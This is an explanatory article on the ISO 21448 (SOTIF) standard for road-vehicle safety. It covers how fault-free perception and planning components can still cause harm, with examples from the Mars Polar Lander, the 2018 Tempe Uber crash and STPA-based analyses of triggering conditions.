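# Building safe autonomous systems from components that can be wrong without being faulty: the design problem under ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

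## Components that work as designed and still give wrong answers

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is a branch of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with the harm a vehicle can do when its hardware and software have no fault but still misjudge the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on the subject is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive their surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless cars. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software bugs.

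ISO 21448 addresses events like the following invented one. A car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 50 km/h through fog on a wet road when a pedestrian in a grey coat steps off the kerb. The camera, the processor running the detection software and the brakes all passed their tests before the car left the factory, and all are working as designed. But fog scatters light and lowers the contrast between the coat and the road behind it, so the software does not detect the pedestrian until the car is 12 m away. The car needs roughly 23 m to stop, with 4 m travelled before the brakes take effect and 19 m of braking at 5 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at nearly 40 km/h, though an inspection afterwards would find no faulty part.

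The distances are illustrative, but cameras are known to detect pedestrians unreliably in rain. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one of its examples.

### From sensor to brake

Engineers commonly describe such a system as a chain of sensing, planning and acting. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, which perception software turns into a world model, the system's internal picture of the road and the objects on it. Planning software predicts how those objects will move and chooses a path and a speed. The steering, motor and brakes carry out the plan. An error early in the chain passes to the later parts, which work as designed but use wrong information. If the perception software misses an object in fog, for example, the planning software may choose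 a path and a speed that would be safe only on an empty road.

The error can also arise after perception, in prediction. Fu and colleagues describe a road test in which an automated car turned right at a T-junction while a pedestrian walked towards its path. The camera-based perception detected and tracked him correctly. Although no part of the system had a fault, the prediction software failed to foresee that he would cross, the car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

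A false negative is a failure to detect something that is there, and a false positive is a detection of something that is not there. A detection that comes too late for the car to stop does the same harm as a false negative. A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and engineers choose the score above which the car reacts. If they set this threshold low, the car detects more of the pedestrians who are hard to detect, but it also brakes for more shadows and steam from manholes. Braking whenever in doubt therefore carries its own risk, because hard braking for nothing on a fast road can lead to a collision from behind.

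### Three meanings of "correct"

People who say that the detector in the fog worked correctly may mean that it had no faults, such as a loose wire, a flipped memory bit or a programming error. They may instead mean that it met its specification, the document that states what it has to do, or that its report matched what was on the road. The detector had no faults, but its report was wrong. Whether it met its specification depends on what the specification required.

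*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It gives the example of a hypothetical requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the distance ahead. No perception system today can meet this requirement "with probability 1", and intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate it.

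If the specification requires a perception system to detect every pedestrian, every system on the market fails it, and the specification can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones. Allowing a miss in, say, one encounter out of ten thousand makes the requirement achievable, but a detector can then meet it in full and still miss a pedestrian in a grey coat. Meeting the specification therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector is right in any particular encounter.

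A specification can also omit a necessary requirement, as in the pothole example given by Werling and colleagues. If the specification does not require the car to slow for a bad road surface, a car that drives into a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262, and an analysis under that standard will produce no safety measure against it.

### Why nobody can write the full specification of a learned component

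Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on specifications. For a brake controller, engineers can specify the brake pressure for each combination of pedal position and wheel speed, then test the controller against that specification. When they find a wrong output, they look for the cause and remove it. Werling and colleagues regard this practice of resolving every error found as the main obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving, because perception keeps producing rare errors no matter how many of them engineers try to fix.

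With a learned detector, the problem starts before testing. The detector is required to find pedestrians, but its input is millions of numbers that record pixel brightness. Nobody knows a rule for those numbers that picks out every pedestrian, including a child in a carnival costume or a man bent double over a pushchair, and nothing else. Without such a rule to program, engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians and adjust a neural network until its outputs agree with the marks.

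The finite set of marked images thus takes the place of the missing specification. Engineers can verify that the processor computes the network exactly as trained. They can also measure how often the network agrees with human markers on images not used in training. But they have no general statement of the right output for images that nobody has collected. A person can judge any one of those images, but only once it exists.

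More testing narrows this gap but does not close it. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied software in accidents for some forty years, cites an estimate that an aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10⁴⁰ possible states. Such a system is far simpler than a car that drives itself in town. Her more important objection is that testing can show only whether software meets its requirements, not whether those requirements are safe. In her experience, virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

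Radars with hand-written software also have noise and blind spots, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods mostly carry over between the two technologies. However, learning removes the reference that an engineer could have used to check the rest of the component's behavior.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The idea that working parts can form a dangerous system is older than automated driving. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced what he called "system accidents" to interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow's cases usually involve several small failures that combine, but in Leveson's account an accident can happen without any component failing.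 The *STPA Primer*, a guide to a hazard analysis method based on her work, distinguishes component-failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component-interaction accidents, which can come from design flaws or unsafe interactions among parts.

Her standard example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that stopped communicating when it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to find out why, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructs the descent in detail.

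Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled when the leg touched the ground. The software then had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as touchdown. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 m, and the jolt produced a brief false signal, which in tests lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spans at least two readings, so the software could store "touchdown" in memory while the lander still hung from its parachute.

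About a minute later, at 40 m, the software began to use the touchdown data. It first checked the sensors for defects and found none, because the jolt had long since ended. But nothing had cleared the stored value, so the software shut down the engines. The lander struck the ground at about 22 m/s. The team that built the software for the next lander fixed the problem by adding one line that resets the value.

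No telemetry came back from the descent, so this explanation remains a reconstruction. The board could not rule out other causes but had "little doubt" about this one. When engineers unfolded the legs of the next lander in a cold vacuum chamber, both trials produced a signal that would have stopped the engines early.

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five losses, concludes that in most cases the components operated according to their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. JPL's report, on the other hand, states that the lander's software did not behave as intended. Both descriptions are correct because the mission had more than one specification. The requirements for the whole system included an instruction not to use the touchdown data until shortly before landing, but engineers left it out when they carried the requirements over into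 the software document. The programmers therefore met the software requirements they were given, but the software did not meet the system requirements. The people who tested the legs knew that the sensor could give a false signal, but the software designers did not.

Leveson draws a general rule from cases like this in *Engineering a Safer World*: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The lander's parts show why it is not sufficient. Reliability is also unnecessary, because a system can be safe with a part that often errs, provided something else catches the errors in time.

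The missed pedestrian only partly fits this account. On Mars, a correct report of a jolt became dangerous because of how another component stored it. In the fog, a single component that an engineer can identify gives a wrong answer. The account still applies to how that wrong answer leads to harm. The same miss is harmless if a radar detects the pedestrian, if the car is already crawling because of poor visibility, or if the driver brakes. An engineer therefore can't tell how dangerous the car is from the detector's error rate alone.

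### What the driver conceals

For most of the history of driver assistance, the driver caught the system's errors. SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only briefly. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels, the driver watches the road the whole time.

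At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over on request. The system drives by itself only inside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The ODD of BMW's Level 3 system, for instance, is motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over inside its ODD, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

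Up to Level 2, when the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, an attentive driver sees the pedestrian and brakes, so the miss causes no crash and often leaves no record. Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping system to explain how designers can build on this. No driver can control a violent jerk of the steering, so a simple limiter, which needs no perception, caps the steering force. The remaining errors are gentle drifts out of the lane, which the driver can most likely correct. One such drift in a thousand hours may then be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate a rate like that. Having a driver also eases the conflict between missed and false detections. Makers of emergency braking can set it to react only to nearly certain detections, since a miss leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the system.

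Companies that test automated cars in California report disengagements, when automated driving stops and a person takes over. These reports give some idea of how much the cars rely on a human. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found that functional insufficiencies, ISO 21448's term for shortcomings like the one in the fog, caused five times as many as faults did. The ratio is rough because the companies describe causes in differing detail and often ambiguously. A disengagement also does not necessarily mean that an accident was close.

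From Level 3 upwards this protection largely disappears. A Level 3 driver must respond to a request to take over, but Fu and colleagues warn that the time may be too short. A false negative is worse, because the pedestrian is missing from the system's world model and so nothing triggers a request. A narrow ODD reduces the number of pedestrians and foggy evenings that the system meets, but the car then has to detect when it is leaving its ODD, and detecting fog is another perception task. Designers can also no longer favour misses over false alarms, since the car now has to deal with the consequences of both.

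The components will sometimes be wrong without having a fault that would reveal the error. The design problem is therefore to combine them into a vehicle that stays acceptably safe with nobody watching the road and does not stop so often that it is useless.

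## How ISO 21448 describes the problem

The standard describes an accident without faults as a chain of causes, and most of the work it requires is finding and breaking links in that chain. ISO (2022) defines the links in Clause 3, and the invented car in the fog can illustrate each term.

### From triggering condition to harm

The chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off the wrong response. In the fog example, it is the combination of fog and a grey coat. Triggering conditions can be ordinary. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes unnecessarily.

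A triggering condition causes trouble only if it activates a weakness in the system. ISO calls this weakness a functional insufficiency and divides it into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's range, a processor's speed or, in the fog, the detector's ability to pick out a low-contrast shape. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what engineers required of the system. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose following distance is incompletely specified, so the car drives too close to the one in front. The car in the fog may have had this kind of insufficiency too. If its specification didn't require it to slow down when visibility fell, it was complying with the specification when it held 50 km/h.

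ISO 21448 defines both kinds of functional insufficiency by their effects. Engineers call a weakness a potential functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and a functional insufficiency after that. If no driving decision depends on the colour of a balloon, a camera that confuses red balloons with orange ones has a limitation but not a functional insufficiency.

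When the triggering condition activates a component's weakness, the component gives a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. In the fog example, the world model contains no pedestrian until he is 12 m away. Fu and colleagues classified road-test errors by output insufficiency because outsiders can observe it. Many test cars display their world model, so a viewer can compare it with the street, whereas finding the underlying weakness takes detailed knowledge of the hardware and software.

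The output insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when the whole vehicle acts on it, here by failing to brake. The hazard is the potential for harm that this behaviour creates. ISO 21448 takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a car can be a source of harm under the definition even when nothing in it malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) interprets this change as shifting the emphasis to what the vehicle does.

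*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes a hazardous event as hazardous behaviour in conditions where it can lead to harm. For example, failing to brake injures nobody on an empty road but can injure a pedestrian in the lane. Even then, the driver may prevent the harm by braking, or the pedestrian by jumping back.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort the conditions of a scenario by which steps of the chain they affect. In the fog example, the colour of the coat affects the camera image but not what happens once the car has failed to brake. The grip of the road affects only the latter, and the presence of the pedestrian affects both. Engineers estimating how bad a failure to brake would be can therefore leave the coat out of their model, and they need it only when they ask why the car might fail to brake.

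Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main criticism is that the standard's chain does not account for time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one camera frame but finds him in the next, the car can compensate by braking a little harder. If the detector keeps missing him throughout the approach, the car hits him. They therefore define dangerous errors as patterns, for instance by the total time the detector loses an obstacle while the car approaches it.

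Drivers can contribute to harm in two ways. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town may cause the car to run a stop sign that the function was not designed to detect. ISO calls this direct misuse and treats it as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep at Level 2 does not cause the car to make a mistake, but cannot correct one if it occurs. ISO calls this indirect misuse. In one of ISO's examples, harm requires a sleeping or distracted driver and two insufficiencies: the perception system sends the car along a wrong path, and the driver-monitoring camera does not detect the inattention.

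### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

Suppose the car in the fog can detect pedestrians only with its one camera. The detector's weakness then leads directly to a failure to brake, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If engineers add a radar that can trigger the brakes by itself, this weakness leads to a failure to brake only when the radar also misses the pedestrian. It is then a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

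The detector is identical in both cars, but ISO notes that an insufficiency's classification depends on the system's architecture.

ISO illustrates the point with an architecture that fuses two diverse sensors. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both sensors do, but one false detection is enough to make it brake unnecessarily. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, unnecessary braking requires two false detections, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking. An engineer therefore has to classify an insufficiency separately for each hazardous behaviour.

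The classification also affects how much testing the standard requires. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the relevant passage, which allows lower validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies "subject to independence considerations". A validation target is the test result engineers must reach before they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to qualify for lower targets, each channel must be able to do the job alone, the vehicle must be safe as long as one channel is right, and an analysis must either show that the channels share no weaknesses or account for those they share.

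An invented example shows how much testing independent channels can save. Suppose a car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. Testers would need about 300 million encounters without a miss to demonstrate this for a single channel with 95% confidence. With two independent channels, each may miss one pedestrian in 10,000, because the chance that both miss the same one is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000. Each channel would then need about 37,000 encounters without a miss, at 97.5% confidence.

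The whole saving depends on the two channels making errors independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in fog too thick for either channel to detect a pedestrian, each can still meet its own target, but the car misses 10,000 times as many pedestrians as it should. ISO's definition allows for this case, since a multiple-point insufficiency can need several triggering conditions or just one. Whether real channels are independent enough has to be measured, as a later section discusses. Betschinske and colleagues add that testers can claim the saving only if they know how the system's channels work and what the channels share.

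### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system. An encounter with a pedestrian in a grey coat in fog may belong to Area 2 for a car with one camera and to Area 1 for a car that also has a good radar. For the car with one camera, the scenario is in Area 3 until someone thinks of it or meets it on the road, and then it moves to Area 2. An effective change to the car moves it to Area 1, but a later software update can make it hazardous again.

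The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes this as reducing the probability that scenarios in these areas lead to hazardous behaviour. The number of scenarios matters less, because a common one, such as low sun over a wet road, can contribute more risk than a hundred rare ones.

Engineers can repeat a scenario from Area 2 on a test track until they are satisfied, but they don't know what the scenarios in Area 3 are, so they have to drive or simulate widely and estimate how much they have missed. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) calls reducing unknown hazardous scenarios the main goal of the standard.

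### The work from Clause 5 to Clause 13

ISO 21448 sets out the work in nine clauses that form a loop. Under Clause 5, developers specify the function and its design, including the ODD and the driving policy (the rules for acceptable driving).

Under Clause 6, developers look for hazardous behaviour without yet asking about its causes. According to Betschinske and colleagues, they can then drop a behaviour if every hazard arising from it either causes no harm or is generally controllable. Otherwise they have to set an acceptance criterion, the limit on the risk that may remain at release. ISO 21448 offers several principles for choosing it, including that the new system should be at least as safe as comparable existing ones and that it should prevent more harm than it causes.

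*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that automated driving needs a more rigorous evaluation of risk than older functions did, and that this filter, in Clause 6.4 of ISO 21448, can look like a step backwards from the hazard grades in ISO 26262. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the grade, from ASIL A to D, determines how rigorously they have to work.

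Under Clause 7, developers search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, estimate how often hazardous behaviour would result, and decide whether the system can meet its acceptance criterion without changes. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but no reference to a method for identifying insufficiencies of specification.

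*When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to neural-network driving models that must cope with noisy sensor data. A single noise limit for all scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios studied. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario under Clause 7.3, plus a cap under Clause 6.5 on how often severe errors occur. The cap is necessary because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error in the car's path while one causes severe errors far more often.

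If the system can't meet its criterion, developers change the system under Clause 8 and return to Clause 5 with a new specification. ISO groups the changes under four headings.

- **System modification** alters the car itself. Fu and colleagues give the example of supporting a weak lane-detection algorithm with detailed maps and more exact positioning. Monitors and redundant or diverse channels also belong here, so most of the architectures that this reference compares are system modifications.
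- **Functional restriction** limits what the car does or where it does it, for instance by lowering its top speed or ruling out fog. The price is availability, since a car that refuses to drive in fog is of no use on a foggy morning.
- **Handing over authority** gives control to the driver.
- **Addressing misuse** covers measures such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

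Once the developers think the design is good enough, they plan under Clause 9 how to prove it, which includes turning the acceptance criterion into validation targets. An annex to the standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation, which uses human drivers as the benchmark. The total distance that all vehicles travel in a year, divided by the number of rear-end collisions, gives the average distance between collisions. The system may not brake unnecessarily more often than once in that distance.

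If such events occur at random and independently, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the distance that test cars have to cover without a single one is

τ = −ln(α) / A

where A is the acceptable number of events per kilometre and α is the tolerated probability that a system worse than acceptable passes by luck. For α = 5%, the numerator is about 3. If human drivers had one rear-end collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the test cars would have to drive 3 million km without braking once for nothing. A single event fails the test. The testers can't then simply drive on to improve the average, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass.

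The criterion in this example is deliberately strict, since most false braking does not end in a collision. ISO lets developers take this into account. If one false braking in a hundred led to a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking would be a hundred times higher and the test distance a hundred times shorter. Werling and colleagues object that, for Level 3 and above, the standard also suggests breaking the vehicle's target down into targets for its components but is vague about how.

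Clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the whole vehicle. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, for which the recommended methods include long-term fleet tests and exploratory drives. Under Clause 12, reviewers examine the accumulated evidence and recommend for or against release. Clause 13 requires the manufacturer to monitor cars on the road after they are sold, check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, and feed new problems back into the process.

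### What the standard leaves out

Besides faults, ISO 21448 excludes attacks on a vehicle's computers, which a separate cybersecurity standard covers. It also excludes harm caused directly by a technology, such as an eye injury from a lidar beam, and most electrical, fire and chemical hazards. Nor does it cover functions with well-established safety methods, such as airbags and stability control.

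The distinction between functional insufficiencies and faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, which come from the design and affect every copy of a product. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from that function.

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, including a driver who dozes off or trusts the system too much, but not deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use. It also covers remote operators when their decisions can create a hazard.

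### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

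ISO had published nothing on SOTIF when the crash happened, and the standard applies to production cars, so its terms fit the case only in hindsight. The timeline below combines the NTSB's findings with details from Bus & Motorcoach News, WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) and *Blind Spot*, from the education site DeepLearning.AI.

| Time before impact | What happened |
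|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | It keeps changing its classification of her and resets its tracking each time. |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane. The system takes her for a stationary object and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | It identifies her as a bicycle moving into the car's path and drops the plan. The car is travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h). |
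| 0.2 s | It alerts the operator that it has begun a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph. |

The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The sensors detected her when the car was still about 100 m away, so the problem was in how the software processed the sensor data.

The perception software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Its unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and each wrong label was an output insufficiency.

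The discarded tracking history is harder to classify. Software needs an object's past positions to predict its path. *Blind Spot* describes how each new label erased that record, so the system did not recognise that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. Resetting the tracker was a design choice that the software carried out correctly, so it is an insufficiency of specification, but in the specification of a component rather than of how the car should drive.

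These two weaknesses were harmful mainly in combination, which makes them multiple-point insufficiencies in ISO's terms. The tracker would have kept its history if the label had been stable, and the changing labels would have done much less damage if that history had survived relabelling. One ordinary triggering condition activated both weaknesses. The car's redundant sensors did not help because radar, lidar and camera all fed the same classification and tracking process, and the error arose there.

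The clearest insufficiency of specification was that the software did not expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk, which better sensors would not have corrected. The NTSB wrote, "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019).

Another insufficiency of specification concerned the car's response. According to METRO Magazine's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to intervene. This is another case of the trade-off between missed and false detections, because Uber prevented unnecessary hard braking by also giving up automatic hard braking when it was needed. The car was about 21 m from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 5 m/s², as in the fog example, it would have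 needed about 32 m to stop, so it would still have hit her, but at about 37 km/h instead of more than 60 km/h.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had placed her phone, and did not see Herzberg in time. Under ISO 21448, this would be indirect misuse, and the lack of an effective way to prevent or detect it is a further insufficiency. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one.

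The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. In the ISO model, by contrast, the car's hazardous behaviour is the source of the harm, and the failure to control it is a contributing factor. Uber's account of its software changes supports the ISO model's emphasis on the car's behaviour. The company told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

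### Editions of the standard

ISO published its first document on SOTIF in January 2019, ten months after the crash. It was a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary form of standard, and dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but additional measures might be necessary.

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the full standard between January and April 2021, and the first edition appeared in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, clarified the hazard model and added Clause 13 on cars already in use. Between the draft and the final text, ISO removed the word "hazardous" from the titles of Clauses 10 and 11, which now refer to the evaluation of "known" and "unknown" scenarios. The broader titles fit the work better because testers often can't tell whether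 a scenario is hazardous until they have evaluated it.

ISO is preparing a second edition. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the revision. The project's latest recorded stage, reached on 3 July 2026, is 20.20, at which ISO's experts begin to study a working draft. The draft still has to pass through committee and a vote of the national bodies. Its published scope has the same wording as that of the 2022 edition, which remains in force.

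## The view that triggering conditions should be found and removed

The most direct answer to the design problem is to find what makes the components wrong and address it before the car goes on sale. Once engineers know that a camera fails to detect people in grey coats in fog, they can add a radar, bar the car from driving in fog, or have it ask the driver to take over. They can then record the condition, the weakness it exposes, the measure and the test of that measure, and an auditor can check each entry years later. A measured failure rate is less useful to the auditor because it shows how often the car goes wrong but not what to change.

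Analysis can also start while the car is still a concept and its design is easy to change. The crash in Tempe is a good argument for doing so. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Developers don't need road testing to know that people do this, and a team that had gone through a list of things pedestrians do would very probably have noticed the omission.

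How much a manufacturer gains from all this depends on how good the search is.

### From a late brake command to low sun

STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed from her account of how accidents happen. Analysts draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands to actuators, the actuators change the car's motion, and sensors report the result to the controller. The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe, whether or not anything has broken. Guide words prompt them to consider whether the controller might fail to give the command, give a wrong one, give it too early or too late, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon.

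Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, examined whether STPA can identify triggering conditions for a Level 4 vehicle. ISO 21448 suggests the method, but the example in its annex identifies only "causal factors", which may be triggering conditions, insufficiencies or wrong outputs. The team therefore added a final step in which analysts name the triggering condition and the insufficiency that connects it to the rest. The table shows one of their examples, a late reaction to a person in the road.

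| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies or is injured. |
| Hazard | The car comes closer to a pedestrian than an appropriate minimum distance. |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane. |
| Unsafe control action | The braking command comes too late. |
| Loss scenario | The perception system supplies wrong information. |
| Functional insufficiency | The sensors the designers chose do not cope well enough with glare. |
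| Triggering condition | The sun is low. |

In a neighbouring branch of the analysis, the controller gives no braking command. One possible reason is a poor estimate of the car's own motion, and analysts must then look for the conditions that could trigger that poor estimate.

The team worked from this one hazard and two behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop, and swerving out of the lane towards a nearby pedestrian. Using the guide words, they identified 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote operator and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other 12. They dropped 48 of these, mainly because the cause was a fault in a control unit or a communication network, and kept the 55 relevant to SOTIF.

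Graubohm and colleagues connected these 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions appear in more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios have as many as 14 possible triggers. Readers can't infer from this list how many triggers exist, because the team deliberately kept it coarse. ISO's annex distinguishes rain, sleet, hail, fog, falling snow and snow on the ground, among others, whereas the team wanted only enough variety to try out the method.

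Because of these links, if the analysts forget a hazardous behaviour, they also miss every unsafe command, scenario and trigger behind it. STPA does not supply the hazards, so analysts have to provide them at the start. Critics have complained that the method gives so little guidance that it ends in random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that the search is systematic, because it works back from a specific hazard and does not depend on what one expert happens to remember. Their reply is persuasive about the order of the search. But they had no independent list of triggers for the same car against which to count the ones they missed, and they leave open how anyone would check that an STPA was thorough.

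### The highway chauffeur study

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) carried out a much larger analysis for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They studied a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives by itself on divided highways at up to 80 mph (about 130 km/h). The analysis followed the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and covered only keeping and changing lanes, with cameras and radar as the main sensors. They identified some of the triggers using STPA and the rest from the known limits of each sensor and algorithm.

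The team took ideas about odd roads and odd drivers from the coding manuals of the US database of fatal crashes, and used these and other sources to build a list of 210 scenario variables, including a swerving vehicle. When lane markings disappear, a highway chauffeur may follow the car ahead, so an erratic driver in front could lead it out of its lane. To prevent this, the team suggested comparing the path of the car ahead with landmarks beside the road.

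Another variable is crosswind, which, like black ice, a camera cannot detect. Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the car's planned path with its actual path. This is one of their better ideas, because the comparison would reveal anything that pushes the car off course, including disturbances nobody listed.

The study identified four vehicle-level hazards, 59 triggers arising from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other components, 22 triggers related to foreseeable misuse, and 126 example measures. It included no simulation or testing, so it cannot show which triggers matter in traffic or how many measures would work. Some measures only restate the problem, such as one that requires the camera to operate in all weather, including snow, fog and smoke. Many others leave the decisive threshold "TBD". An auditor could find a measure next to every trigger in such a table even if no engineer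 knew how to implement some of the measures.

The counts also depend on how finely the triggers are divided. Low-contrast lane markings are a single entry, but the team shows how to split it into raised dots, short markings in roadworks, a change from asphalt to concrete, and so on almost without end. The 2019 document did not specify a level of detail, so a list of 59 triggers is not necessarily three times as thorough as a list of 18.

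### Repairing a planner on paper

In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) used their analysis to redesign a trajectory planner for German motorways that uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 50 milliseconds, the planner computes the best path for the next six seconds within limits such as the edges of the lane and the distance to other vehicles. The car follows each path only until the planner computes the next one. Conrad and Schildbach assumed that perception delivers accurate maps and a complete list of nearby objects, so most of the weaknesses they found are in the planning.

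Their numbering goes up to 40 for triggering conditions and 14 for functional insufficiencies. A table lists a measure for each combination or marks it for further analysis. Side wind, for example, can cause oscillations between the planner and the controller that steers the car along the path. Their measure is to keep the first 200 milliseconds of the previous path unchanged each time the planner computes a new one. This delays the car's reaction to a sudden obstacle by 200 milliseconds, which they accept because human drivers typically need 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react.

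Other measures leave further work to be done. Drivers in a traffic jam on a German motorway have to leave a corridor for ambulances, which the original planner could not do. Conrad and Schildbach add a special driving mode for this, but another part of the car must recognise the situation and request the mode. They also add a backup planner with a more accurate tyre model, but must then keep the car from switching back and forth between the two planners. Where two lanes merge and nobody clearly has right of way, the car may wait indefinitely. They see no safe solution without a planner that models how other drivers will respond to the car, and such planners are still a subject of research.

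The redesign shows the audit trail at its best, since a reader can trace one trigger, a wild boar on the motorway, to an insufficiency and then to a measure. But the redesign includes no simulation results, and the authors mark many entries as potential problems that only simulation or road tests can confirm.

### Trees and networks of causes

Tables like these link causes to effects but do not show which combinations of causes are sufficient. Engineers use a cause tree for that. It is a fault tree, a standard tool for analysing broken parts, with triggering conditions and insufficiencies in place of faults. The hazardous behaviour is at the top, and its causes branch below it through AND and OR gates. For a car in which either the camera or the radar can trigger the brakes, an AND gate joins "the camera misses the pedestrian" and "the radar misses the pedestrian" under "the car fails to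 brake". Below the camera's miss, an OR gate joins fog, glare and its other causes. Engineers then identify the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the hazardous behaviour. If one of those sets contains only one insufficiency, the car has a single-point insufficiency in ISO's sense.

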